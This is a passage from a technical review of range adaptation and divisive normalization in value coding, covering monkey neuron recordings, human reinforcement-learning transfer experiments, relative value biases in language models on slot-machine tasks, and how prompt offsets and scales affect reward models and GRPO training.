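|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 4 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 0 to 10 | 8 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 0 to 20 | 4 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 20 | 8 | 10 | 0.5 |

Widening the range of apple juice halves the response, while changing the other juice makes no difference in either context. Slow adaptation only partly explains why the other juice has no effect. Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017) report in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* that each offer value cell adapts to the range of its own juice, regardless of the other juice's range. Even a long run of unusually large offers of grape juice should therefore leave the response to apple juice unchanged.

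Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also use range adaptation to reinterpret Schultz's results. If the raisin has a value of 3, the apple 2 and the cereal 1, then values run from 2 to 3 in the block with raisins, and the neuron codes the apple as 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the block with cereal, values run from 1 to 2, and the neuron codes the apple as 1. The neuron only has to adjust its scale to the range of values in each block, without any information about which food the monkey prefers. This account requires a neuron that responds to the value of several foods, since the raisins would not affect an offer value cell for apple alone. Chosen value cells also adapt to their range, so they could produce this pattern.

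The reinterpretation is plausible, mainly because neurons recorded in later studies responded in proportion to several different amounts of juice, which a code for rank wouldn't predict. The apple data can't show whether the reinterpretation is correct, because each block had only two foods.

### Recovering the original value

If range adaptation were not corrected, an experimenter could give an animal almost any preference by changing the largest offer. In an example from Rustichini and colleagues, offers of juice A range from 0 to 2 drops and offers of juice B from 0 to 5. One drop of A and 2.5 drops of B each produce half the maximum response, so an animal that compared raw firing rates would treat these amounts as equal. If the largest offer of B doubled to 10 drops, the animal would treat one drop of A as equal to 5 drops of B.

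They tested this on two monkeys in 220 sessions, halving or doubling the range of one juice between the two blocks of each session. If the monkeys compared uncorrected firing rates, the relative value of the two juices should have changed by a factor of two. The average ratio of relative values between the blocks was 1.006, which is indistinguishable from no change.

Some later stage must therefore compensate for the adaptation. In principle, the correction is simple:

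$$V = V_{\min} + \text{coded value} \times (V_{\max} - V_{\min})$$

Absolute value can still be recovered if the later stage has access to the range. Rustichini and colleagues propose that the brain corrects for the range by changing the strength of the connections between offer value cells and the neurons that receive their signals. If juice A's range of values is twice as wide as juice B's, the connections from juice A's cells should be about twice as strong. The behavioural results show that some correction takes place, but not where or how, and they leave the mechanism for future experiments to test.

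Adaptation is useful even if a later stage reverses its effect, because the noise enters before the correction. In the earlier example, strengthening the connections would multiply the difference between 2.0 and 2.4 spikes and their random variation by the same factor, so the animal would still be right only 58 percent of the time. Rustichini and colleagues prove for a linear decision model that, when responses are linear, complete range adaptation gives the highest expected payoff even with the correction.

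Their model also predicts that choices should be less precise when the range is wide, because the same number of spikes has to cover more values. The correlation between the width of the range and the precision of choices was −0.41 across 73 sessions with one monkey and −0.26 across 91 sessions with another. Both correlations are statistically significant, though much of the variation must have other causes.

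To estimate how much adaptation helps, the researchers measured how much of the possible gain over random choice the monkeys missed, which averaged about 5 percent. In a simulation, halving the steepness of the choice curve raised the loss to 15 percent, and dividing the steepness by ten raised the loss to 55 percent. The true benefit of adaptation depends on how flat the curve would be without it, which nobody can observe directly.

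The shape of the neurons' responses was not optimal. If an animal always chooses between one drop of juice A and some amount of juice B, and one drop of A is worth two of B, the ideal neuron for B would signal only whether the offer is above or below two drops. Most sessions had offers much like this, but the responses stayed close to a straight line, and only the slope changed. Rustichini and colleagues suggest that this rigidity may help keep choices transitive, because the ideal shape for one juice would vary with the other juice on offer.

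### Adaptation is only partial

Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex*, recorded from two male rhesus monkeys and changed the range of values within each session, so they could follow the same neurons from one range to another. Responses adapted partially to both the lowest and the highest value.

Suppose a neuron fires 20 spikes for a reward worth 10 when values run from 0 to 20, and 40 spikes for the maximum. If the range narrows to 0 to 10, complete adaptation would raise its response to the same reward from 20 spikes to 40. With partial adaptation, the response might rise only to 30. The neuron then uses less than its full firing range, but its firing rate retains some information about absolute value, because the best reward in the narrow range produces fewer spikes than the best reward in the wide range. A single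 response is still ambiguous, since 30 spikes could represent a reward worth 10 in the narrow range or 15 in the wide one.

Incomplete adaptation to the minimum creates a separate problem by adding noise. If the lowest offer is worth 5 and the neuron doesn't fully adjust to that, it fires some spikes even for the worst offer, and those spikes don't help distinguish the offers. Other neurons fire more for lower values, and the balance between the two populations affects how much this matters. In a simulated decision model, Conen and Padoa-Schioppa found that expected payoff was highest for an intermediate range of values, not the narrowest.

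Partial adaptation may also explain why neurons appear to adapt in some studies and not in others, since an incomplete change is easy to miss in a small sample. *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards* reports that about 15 percent of neurons in the rat lateral orbitofrontal cortex had the pattern expected from adaptation, responding more strongly to a reward after an unrewarded trial than after a rewarded one.

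### Dividing by everything on offer

Neurons in a monkey's lateral intraparietal cortex help direct its eyes. Each responds to one part of the visual scene, called its response field, and becomes more active before the monkey looks there. Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011), in *Reward-value based gain control*, recorded from these neurons while varying the rewards for looking at different targets. A neuron's response depended on both the reward for the target in its response field and the rewards for targets elsewhere.

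They found that divisive normalization, a rule familiar from studies of vision, described this dependence precisely. In a simple form, the response to option $i$ is

$$R_i = K\,\frac{V_i}{\sigma + \sum_j V_j},$$

where $K$ is a gain that sets the maximum response, $\sigma$ is a constant, and the sum covers every option present, including $i$. With $K = 100$ and $\sigma = 10$, two options worth 10 and 20 produce responses of 25 and 50. Adding a third option worth 20 increases the denominator from 40 to 60.

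| Option | Response with two options | Response with three options |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 10 | 25 | 16.7 |
| Worth 20 | 50 | 33.3 |
| Added option worth 20 | – | 33.3 |

The 20 still gets twice the response of the 10, but the gap has shrunk from 25 to 16.7. Range adaptation would predict no change, because the new option lies within the existing range. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (Bavard and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding options in itself matters only under divisive normalization.

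Absolute values are recoverable from this code too, provided that $\sigma$ isn't zero. Subtracting all the responses from $K$ and rearranging gives

$$V_i = \sigma\,\frac{R_i}{K - \sum_j R_j}.$$

With two options, the first has a value of 10 × 25 / (100 − 75), or 10. With three, its value is 10 × 16.7 / (100 − 83.3), which is again 10. But a later stage would need all the responses to calculate this, and the result would be very sensitive to noise when the options' total value is high. If the total were 990, the responses would add up to 99, and overestimating that sum by 0.5 would double every recovered value. If $\sigma$ were zero, the responses would always add up to $K$ and would preserve only the ratios between the values.

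The parietal results need not conflict with menu invariance in the orbitofrontal cortex. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai stress that orbitofrontal values belong to goods, such as a particular juice, whereas the parietal neurons respond to places where the monkey might look. The monkey can make only one eye movement at a time, so it makes some sense to weigh each possible movement against its competitors. The brain could calculate the value of each juice separately and normalize when it selects a movement.

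That division between brain areas is probably too simple. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* (Yamada, Louie and colleagues, 2018) reported divisive normalization in the orbitofrontal cortex itself when monkeys chose freely, although the formula fitted poorly when only one option offered a reward. The recorded neurons were in the medial part, which has different connections from the central part where Padoa-Schioppa's group recorded. In *Reward salience but not spatial attention dominates the value representation* (Zhang, Xie and Yang, 2022), two monkeys saw pairs of pictures associated with different amounts of juice. Orbitofrontal responses mostly reflected the more rewarding picture and only weakly the other, even when the task directed the monkeys' attention to the less rewarding one. A picture's effect on these neurons must therefore depend on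 what appears beside it. But the monkeys were detecting a change in brightness, not choosing a juice, so menu invariance might still hold during choices.

Louie, LoFaro and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic divisive normalization predicts time-varying value coding in decision-related circuits*, found that the other options begin to influence parietal neurons after the neurons' initial response to value. The order was different in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that also controls eye movements. In *Transforming absolute value to categorical choice in primate superior colliculus*, responses depended on the menu just after a monkey fixated an item. Late in the fixation, responses on trials where the monkey chose another item no longer depended on the menu. The two studies measure time from different events, so their results aren't directly comparable, but averaging over a whole trial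 could hide a change in whether responses depend on the other options.

### A third option and the choices people make

If the brain bases choices on normalized values, a third option could make it harder to choose between the other two, depending on how the noise changes with the responses. Suppose each response in the table above varies randomly with a standard deviation of 20. With two options, the response to the 10 exceeds the response to the 20, producing an error, about 19 percent of the time. With three, the error rate rises to about 28 percent because the gap between the responses shrinks while the noise stays the same. If the responses are Poisson spike counts, the noise also shrinks, though by less than the gap, and the error rate rises only from 0.2 to 0.9 percent. If the noise shrinks in proportion to the responses, the third option has no effect.

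*Cortical computations underlying decision-making*, a research summary from a New York University group, draws on modelling and human choice experiments to argue that normalization combined with neural noise can explain many violations of rational choice theory. In an experiment the group published in 2013, people choosing among three snack foods were less accurate at choosing between the best two when the third was more valuable. *Adaptive neural coding* (Louie, Glimcher and Webb, 2015) suggests that such errors come from mechanisms that evolved to make the best choices possible within the brain's physical limits.

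In 2020, Sebastian Gluth and colleagues reported two experiments, one of them a direct replication, and neither reproduced the snack result. They found that a valuable third option drew people's eyes, and they proposed that attention, not normalization, explains how that option influences decisions. Supporters of normalization replied that normalization does affect such choices.

The behavioural evidence for divisive normalization is therefore weaker than the neural evidence. Parietal neurons could still be normalized despite the failure to find the effect in snack choices, because the change in errors can be very small if noise falls along with the responses. But the failure does mean that we can't infer the size of a behavioural effect from the formula alone. Learning experiments by Bavard and colleagues also favour range adaptation over the divisive rule, at least for values that people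 learn from experience.

Normalization may also extend over time. *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior* describes a model whose denominator includes past rewards, and reports that monkeys' choices adapted to recent rewards as the model predicts. This result is compatible with the stable preferences that Rustichini and colleagues found, because adaptation can make choices more or less precise without changing which amounts of two juices an animal treats as equal.

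### Whether the brain computes a value at all

All these formulas assume that the brain starts with a value $V$ and rescales it. In 2021, Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued that the brain may not, by default, represent economic value as an amount on a common scale and use it to make choices. An animal could learn directly what to do in each situation, or use simple rules that compare options without giving each a value. Neurons whose firing rises with value might then be responding to something correlated with value, such as how strongly a reward attracts attention.

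In Zhang, Xie and Yang's experiment, spatial attention can't explain why the more rewarding picture dominated the orbitofrontal response, because the monkeys' behaviour and activity in another part of the prefrontal cortex showed that they were attending to the cued location. But the researchers describe the rewarding picture as more salient, and its salience rises with its value, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

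Other findings support the value theory. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) traces the theory back to early recordings of neurons that responded to an odour associated with a juice. Their response weakened after the animal had drunk its fill of that juice, although the odour was the same. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai cite a study in which people with orbitofrontal damage made intransitive choices between foods more often than healthy people did. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory used electrical stimulation to show that the offer values encoded in the orbitofrontal cortex have a causal role in choice.

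These results are good evidence that the region contributes to choosing and that its neurons track more than a reward's physical properties. They are weaker evidence that the neurons encode value on a common scale. Damage could make choices inconsistent by disrupting learned rules rather than values, and stimulation could bias a comparison even if its inputs aren't amounts on a single scale. Choices between rewards that an animal has never seen together would be more informative. An animal that had stored a value for each reward could choose consistently right away, whereas a rule learned for one pair might not apply to another.

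## Carrying learned values into a new context

Psychologists use a two-phase experiment to test whether people store a value for each reward. In the learning phase, people choose repeatedly between symbols that always appear in the same pairs, and they see what the symbols pay. In the transfer test, they choose between symbols from different pairs, usually without seeing further payoffs. They can choose correctly straight away if they have learned what each symbol pays, but will make predictable mistakes if they have learned only which symbol was better in each pair.

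### When a 2 beats a 10

Suppose the symbols in one pair are worth 2 points and 1 point, and those in another are worth 20 and 10. A learner with complete range adaptation within each pair codes the better symbol as 1 and the worse as 0. During learning, it always chooses the better symbol in each pair. But in the transfer test, it prefers the 2-point symbol to the 10-point symbol and has no preference between the 2-point and 20-point symbols.

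Most people are less extreme. Hayes and Touchard (2026), in *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data*, describe them with a mixture of two range codes:

$$R(x) = (1-w)\,\frac{x - \min_{\text{all}}}{\max_{\text{all}} - \min_{\text{all}}} + w\,\frac{x - \min_{\text{trial}}}{\max_{\text{trial}} - \min_{\text{trial}}}$$

The first fraction is the payoff's position within the range of the whole experiment (the global range), and the second is its position within the range of the current trial (the local range). The weight $w$ is 0 for a learner that uses only the global range and 1 for a learner that uses only the local range. After each trial, the learner moves its estimate for each symbol part of the way towards $R(x)$, so if a symbol's payoff is always the same, the estimate converges to $R(x)$.

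Payoffs in the example run from 1 to 20, a global range of 19. The 2 is the best payoff in its pair and the 10 is the worst in its own, so the learner prefers the 2 when

$$\frac{1-w}{19} + w > \frac{9(1-w)}{19}, \quad\text{or}\quad 19w > 8(1-w), \quad\text{or}\quad w > \frac{8}{27} \approx 0.30.$$

| Local weight $w$ | Coded value of the 2 | Coded value of the 10 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 10 |
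| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 10 |
| 8/27 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A learner can therefore rely mainly on the global range and still choose wrongly. If the gap between the two options is a share $g$ of the global range, the error occurs once $w$ exceeds $g/(1+g)$. For a gap of a tenth of the range, that threshold is about 0.09. Because $g$ can't exceed 1, a weight above one half always produces the error. Such a learner still retains some information about absolute size, though. With a weight of 0.5, it codes the 20 as 1 and the 2 as only 0.53, so it ranks the four payoffs 20, 2, 10, 1.

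### People make the predicted mistake

Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017), in *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, used symbols that paid the same amount with different probabilities. In one of three experiments, 21 people learned about one pair of symbols that paid 60 and 10 percent of the time, and another pair that paid 80 and 70 percent of the time. When the 60 percent symbol first appeared with the 80 percent symbol, participants tended to choose the 60 percent one. Only this first choice is informative, because participants kept seeing payoffs after the switch and could correct themselves. The researchers repeated the procedure with new symbols in eight blocks.

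Confusion about the new pairings can't easily explain such a preference, since a confused person would choose at random. The other two experiments, with 30 and 24 people, support this. Two symbols had each given a reward 80 percent of the time, one paired with a 20 percent symbol and the other with a 60 percent symbol. Participants preferred the one that had been paired with the 20 percent symbol. They were indifferent between a 70 percent symbol and a 50 percent symbol when each had a reward rate 20 percentage points higher than its partner's. Klein and colleagues also found little sign that people simply repeated the choices they had made most often during learning.

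Their model of a relative learner subtracts the partner's payoff without rescaling. It too would prefer the 2 to the 10, because the 2 pays 1 more than its partner and the 10 pays 10 less. But it would prefer the 20 to the 2, whereas a learner with complete range adaptation would be indifferent. Choosing the 2 over the 10 therefore shows that learning was relative, but not which rule the learner used.

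The group of 24 did the task in a brain scanner. In the striatum, blood-oxygen signals rose when the chosen symbol paid and fell when the rejected one did. The signals also rose with the expected value of the rejected symbol, as they should if the striatum tracks the actual difference between the two payoffs minus the expected difference. They tended to fall with the expected value of the chosen symbol, as this account predicts, but that effect did not survive statistical correction. No region had a signal that could have updated the absolute values of both symbols. This is only weak evidence against such a signal, because scanner signals are slow and the sample was small. Klein and colleagues suggest that the brain may represent absolute values too briefly for a scanner to detect.

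Differences in amount produce the same mistake as differences in probability. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) tested 60 people on pairs of symbols. Each pair involved either gains or losses, with stakes of either €1 or 10 cents. In each gain pair, one symbol paid 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent, so the better 10-cent symbol was worth 7.5 cents on average and the worse €1 symbol 25 cents. In the transfer test, people chose the better 10-cent symbol on 71 percent of its appearances and the worse €1 symbol on 41 percent. They also chose the 10-cent symbol more often when the two were paired directly.

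Bavard and colleagues fitted a model that gives weight $\omega$ to a relative payoff, which is 1 for a win of any size and 0 otherwise, and weight $1-\omega$ to the payoff in euros. The better 10-cent symbol then has a value of $0.75\omega + 0.075(1-\omega)$. The worse €1 symbol has a value of 0.25 for any $\omega$, because a win counts as 1 on both scales. The 10-cent symbol has the higher value when $\omega$ exceeds 0.26, and the average $\omega$ fitted to the transfer choices was 0.50.

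The weight on relative value was higher when people saw more payoffs, averaging 0.34 in an experiment that revealed only the chosen symbol's payoff and 0.58 in one that revealed both payoffs on half the trials. It also seems to grow with experience, since a purely absolute model predicted choices better in the first half of learning and a purely relative one did better in the second. People who could say afterwards that the symbols had come in fixed pairs, and how many pairs there were, tended to have higher weights, so relative coding in this task is probably not a slow, passive kind of habituation.

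Rescaling also helps people learn from differences of a few cents, which are otherwise hard to learn from, by making them as large as differences in euros. People with higher weights chose better in the 10-cent pairs during learning but worse in the transfer test. The weight accounted for 19 percent of the variance between people in those pairs and 42 percent in the transfer test.

### Which rule people use to rescale payoffs

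The preference for a good symbol from a poor pair fits both range adaptation and divisive normalization, which divides each payoff by the sum of the payoffs present. To distinguish between these rules, Bavard and colleagues ran eight experiments with 500 people in total in their 2023 study of value normalization. They varied both the range of payoffs and the number of symbols in a set. The table lists the sets from the main design and the value each rule assigns to the best symbol.

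| Average payoffs in the set | Best symbol, divisive rule | Best symbol, range rule |
|---|---|---|
| 14, 50 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 14, 32, 50 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 14, 86 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 14, 50, 86 | 0.57 | 1 |

In the transfer test, people chose symbols that had been best in sets of three slightly more often than symbols that had been best in pairs. The divisive rule predicts the opposite, so this is strong evidence against the rule for values that people learn from payoffs.

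The simple range rule did better but also had failures. People chose the 86s somewhat more often than the 50s that had been best in their sets, although the rule codes both as 1. It codes the middle symbol in both sets of three as 0.5, halfway between the worst and the best, but people chose the middle symbols about as rarely as the 14s. The researchers improved the fit by raising the coded value to a power. The average power was about 3, which turns 0.5 into about 0.13.

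That power probably depends on the task rather than being a fixed feature of how people value things. During learning, people had hardly ever chosen the middle symbols, because a better one was always available. In two further experiments with 200 people, the researchers made the best symbol unavailable on half or three quarters of the trials in some sets, so people often had to take the middle one. The middle symbols then became much more attractive in the transfer test. Making people look at every symbol's payoff a few times had not had this effect. The model that best fitted these results used one power for payoffs people received and another for payoffs they passed up.

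Participants also rated each symbol's average payoff on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings of symbols that averaged 50 depended on whether the symbol had been the best or the middle one in its set, even though a scale with fixed ends might be expected to bring out absolute values. Choices simulated from the ratings closely matched participants' actual choices.

### Eleven countries, and differences between people

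Nearly all of this evidence came from Western participants. Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2023) ran the test with 561 people in 11 countries, including Japan, Iran, Morocco, India and Argentina, for their preprint *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*. Each symbol paid either 10 points or 1 point, with a probability of 75 or 25 percent. The same people later chose between lotteries with the same payoffs and probabilities written out.

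| Average points from the two options | Chose the better one, learned symbols | Chose the better one, described lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 and 0.25 | 70% | 90% |
| 7.5 and 0.75 | 56% | 90% |
| 2.5 and 0.75 | 33% | 60% |

The last row corresponds to the choice between the 10 and the 2, and people did worse than chance on it in every country. Caution doesn't explain why people who had learned from experience preferred a 75 percent chance of 1 point to a 25 percent chance of 10, because most people took the riskier option in the lotteries, where they could read the odds. In the middle row, both symbols had been the better one in their pairs, and people only just favoured the one that was worth ten times as much.

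The preprint called context-dependent coding a "hardcoded" feature of human cognition. The published version, *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries* (2024), concludes more cautiously that it is consistently present across countries. The data better support the published wording, since the participants averaged 24 years old and similar behaviour in 11 samples could have several causes.

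Averages also hide large differences between people. In an experiment by Hayes and Touchard, 50 people learned four pairs of symbols and then made choices between symbols from different pairs. For example, they chose between a symbol worth 18 points, the better of its pair, and one worth 21, the worse of its pair. Some participants were highly accurate on such choices, but many did much worse than chance. The fitted weights formed two clusters, a larger one of people who learned mainly relative values and a smaller one of people who learned something closer to absolute values, so an average weight near 0.5 might describe hardly anyone. Participants were also more likely to choose the symbol they looked at longer, even when the analysis controlled for the symbols' values, so not every transfer error comes from the stored value.

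These mistakes seem to conflict with the finding that monkeys' preferences between juices stayed the same when the range of one juice doubled. One possible explanation is that a brain can correct for range adaptation only while it knows the range. The monkeys had one current range for each juice. A person in the transfer test has to compare symbols from several learning contexts, and may remember that a symbol was good without remembering what the alternatives were. The studies above don't test this explanation directly.

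### Language models choosing slot machines

In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) gave the same test to four language models that are now several generations old. They described eight slot machines with average payoffs from $15 to $36 in steps of $3. The machines came in four pairs, $15 with $18, $21 with $24 and so on, and each pair appeared five times. Every prompt listed all earlier payoffs. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B learned the pairs well enough for the researchers to analyse their transfer choices. The table shows how often each model chose the better-paying machine in 30 runs. In both comparisons, the $18 machine had been the better of its pair and the other machine the worse of its own.

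| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, 21 over 18 | GPT-4 Turbo, 33 over 18 | Llama-2-70B, 21 over 18 | Llama-2-70B, 33 over 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain record of payoffs | 17% | 90% | 50% | 87% |
| Record states which machine paid more, and by how much | 3% | 63% | 13% | 20% |
| Model estimates both payoffs before choosing | 97% | 100% | 80% | 97% |
| Each payoff on its own line | 87% | 100% | 50% | 87% |

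GPT-4 Turbo evidently had the information it needed and could use it, but did not do so by default. When prompted to estimate the payoffs first, it almost always chose correctly. Forgetting can't be the cause, because the payoffs were in the prompt. They were also clear enough to tell the machines apart. Each machine's payoffs had a standard deviation of $1, so after five observations of each, a gap of $3 is more than four times its standard error. The prompts didn't list the model's own earlier choices, so it can't have been repeating them out of habit.

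In May 2024, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri published a larger study, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-2-70B and Mixtral-8x7B on five tasks, including text versions of the two designs by Bavard's group. They ran each combination of task, model and prompt 30 times, for a total of 1,200 runs.

| Average over tasks and models | Plain record | Record with explicit comparisons |
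|---|---|---|
| Correct choices in the learning phase | 74.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct choices in the transfer test | 77.1% | 73.4% |
| Transfer choices of the option that had done better in its own set | 69.8% | 82.9% |
| Fitted weight on the local range | 0.13 | 0.26 |

Explicit comparisons made the models more accurate in the option sets they had learned and slightly less accurate in new ones. After accounting for differences between tasks and models, the prompt explained 11 percent of the variance in learning accuracy, 4 percent in transfer accuracy and 28 percent in how often the models favoured locally better options. The models favoured those options more than a perfect chooser would in two of the five tasks when given the plain record, and in four when given explicit comparisons.

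Under the threshold formula, a weight of 0.13 is enough to produce an error between $18 and $21, though it is well below the 0.50 that Bavard's group fitted to people with a slightly different formula. The $3 gap is a seventh of the range from $15 to $36, and for a gap of that size any weight above one eighth (0.125) produces an error. This fits the finding that models using the plain record made most of their mistakes on options with similar payoffs.

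Hayes and colleagues also tested Gemma-7B, a model trained to predict text but not further trained as a chatbot. It favoured locally better machines on 61 percent of transfer choices with the plain record and 91 percent with explicit comparisons. A perfect chooser would have favoured them on 62.5 percent. Hayes and colleagues recorded the activations of the 3,072 units in the final layer just before the model named its choice, and tested which units tracked the difference between the two machines in absolute or relative value. With the plain record, 19 percent of the units tracked absolute value and 3 percent tracked relative value. With explicit comparisons, 2 percent tracked absolute value and 72 percent tracked relative value.

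The apparent switch from one code to the other may simply reflect the model's choice, because the final layer at that point largely determines the next word, which is the choice. If a model picks the locally better machine 91 percent of the time, any unit that reflects its choice will also correlate with relative value, so the result doesn't show that the model stored relative values earlier in its processing. Recording activations where the prompt lists each payoff would be a better test.

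A peer-reviewed version, *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025), reports runs from March and April 2024, so it isn't evidence about later models despite its publication date. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) studies a related question, how language models explore when the options have meaningful names. Negative rewards led to much more exploration than equivalent positive ones, and the paper links this to the reward scales common in training text. The models were therefore sensitive to where zero lies, but the experiment concerns exploration and doesn't repeat the transfer test.

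### What the test can show about reward models

None of these experiments tested a reward model, so any lesson for reward models is an inference. The most direct lesson is that accuracy in familiar comparisons doesn't guarantee accuracy in new ones, and that improving the first may even reduce the second. This happened to the people with high relative weights and to the reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained without prompt means.

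The transfer test could also be adapted for reward models by replacing pairs with prompts. Suppose two prompts have two responses each, and trusted ratings put both responses to the second prompt above both responses to the first. Comparisons across the two prompts fall into three types. In a congruent comparison, the better response won within its own prompt and the worse one lost. In a neutral comparison, both won or both lost. In an incongruent comparison, the better response lost within its prompt and the worse one won, like the 10 and the 2.

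The table gives the expected accuracy of four hypothetical scorers. All four rank responses within a prompt perfectly, with a score gap of 1. The last two also shift each prompt's scores by a random offset, drawn from a normal distribution and unrelated to quality.

| Scorer | Congruent | Neutral | Incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct levels for both prompts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Every prompt's scores centred on zero | 100% | 50% | 0% |
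| Random offsets, standard deviation 1 | 76% | 50% | 24% |
| Random offsets, standard deviation 3 | 59% | 50% | 41% |

Congruent comparisons can overstate a scorer's ability, since the second scorer gets them all right even though its scores contain no information about which prompt received better answers. Neutral comparisons test for this information most cleanly, because the advantage of winning within a prompt cancels. Incongruent comparisons test whether the information is strong enough to outweigh that advantage. A random sample of cross-prompt pairs would mix all three kinds, so a scorer could get a respectable average while failing the incongruent comparisons, which are the hardest.

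The experiments with people have an advantage that is difficult to reproduce, because everyone agrees that 10 points are more than 2. Ranking a fair answer to a medical question against an excellent limerick requires a judgement. Using answers that a program can check would avoid some of this difficulty. Human ratings might reintroduce it, because participants' ratings on a fixed scale from 0 to 100 depended on the set in which they had met each symbol. HelpSteer2's annotators may have graded by contrast in a similar way, although they could see the responses and didn't have to remember each one's value.

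The two failures have different causes. A person in these experiments sees the 10 points and then codes them relative to the other available options. A reward model's preference pairs show only which response won, with no equivalent of the 10 points, so its prompt offsets stay undetermined. The resulting errors should also differ, because relative coding overrates options that had weak competitors, while an arbitrary offset does not depend on the competitors.

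A pointwise reward model also can't adapt to options that aren't in its input. Its nearest equivalent to range adaptation comes from training on best-of-$N$ pairs, which pushes a response's score toward its percentile among responses to the same prompt. A mediocre response that beats poor ones can then score as highly as an excellent response that beats good ones, much as a fully range-adapted learner values the 2 as highly as the 20.

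The remedy that worked for GPT-4 Turbo depended on a record of payoffs that the model could consult. A reward model trained only on same-prompt comparisons has no such record, and its offsets may come partly from the language model it started from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama favour words about agency (such as achievement and control), while those built on Gemma favour words about communion (warmth and connection to others). The researchers traced these preferences to the base models and reproduced them in reward models they trained, holding the source and amount of preference data constant. The experiments tested preferences between words, not prompt offsets. But if a starting model can influence preferences even when the comparisons constrain them, it could presumably also influence offsets, which the comparisons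 leave unconstrained.

An LLM judge that reads several candidates at once is closer to the slot-machine experiments, since it has all the evidence in its prompt. Direct comparison helped the judge in Landesberg's audit, but the slot-machine results suggest that telling a judge to focus on the differences between candidates might make its scores less useful for comparing responses to different prompts. A developer could check this by having the same judge score the same responses with and without that instruction, and comparing its accuracy on neutral and incongruent pairs.

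## Methods for comparing scores across contexts

Before correcting a reward model's scores, a developer has to decide what makes a response to one prompt better than a response to another. The better response could be the one that has higher quality by a stated standard, such as a rubric from 0 to 10, the one that improves more on what some reference model would have written, or the one that is more likely to beat what that model would have written. These definitions can rank the same responses differently. In this example, A, B and C answer different prompts, and a trusted rater has graded every response out of 10.

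| Response | Quality | Quality of four reference responses to the same prompt | Improvement over their average | Share of them beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8, 8, 8, 10 | 0.5 | 75% |
| B | 6 | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 1.5 | 50% |
| C | 5 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1.0 | 100% |

A has the highest quality, B is the largest improvement, and C is the most likely to beat a reference. The right ranking depends on the purpose. A company publishing a collection of good answers wants A. A company deciding where to pay for an expensive model instead of a cheaper one should look at improvement, which favours B. A chatbot developer who reports head-to-head win rates gains most from responses like C, even though C is only slightly better than the mediocre responses it is compared with.

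Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that using reference centering to filter responses lowered the average human rating. This is unsurprising, because reference centering measures improvement over a reference.

### Offsets and units in policy optimization

When developers train a language model on reward scores, they usually penalise it for moving too far from a reference model. Researchers call the model in training the policy, $\pi$. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

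$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the policy's average score. The second contains the KL divergence, which is zero when the policy and the reference model give every response the same probability and grows as they diverge. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of diverging. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, use the standard solution to this problem:

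$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

Adding a prompt offset $c(x)$ to every score multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$. This factor cancels, so the optimal policy stays the same. The result holds even if training never reaches the optimum, because the offset raises the average score of every policy by exactly $c(x)$ and so favours none of them.

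A prompt-specific unit does not cancel. Multiplying a prompt's scores by $k(x)$ gives

$$e^{k(x)\,r(x,y)/\beta} = e^{r(x,y)/(\beta/k(x))},$$

which is the solution for the original scores with $\beta$ divided by $k(x)$. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, their scores are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The optimal policy chooses the better one 73 percent of the time. Adding 10 to both scores leaves that figure at 73 percent, but tripling both raises it to 95 percent. A prompt with a large unit thus gets a weaker penalty for leaving the reference model, although nobody decided that it should.

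In practice, offsets can still cause problems in training. Developers estimate the average score from a few sampled responses, so a large offset makes updates noisier unless the algorithm subtracts a baseline. Offsets also no longer cancel if developers clip the scores first. With a ceiling of 5, scores of 3 and 4 remain different, but adding an offset of 2 before clipping turns both into 5.

### Dividing by the spread within a group

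Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, removes both offsets and units. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the algorithm converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, the number that determines how strongly training encourages that response:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Subtracting the group's mean reward cancels any shared offset, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any positive scale factor. In a group of two, rewards of 0 and 1 give advantages of −1 and 1, and so do rewards of 0.50 and 0.51. Like range adaptation in neurons, this spreads whatever differences are present across the full scale.

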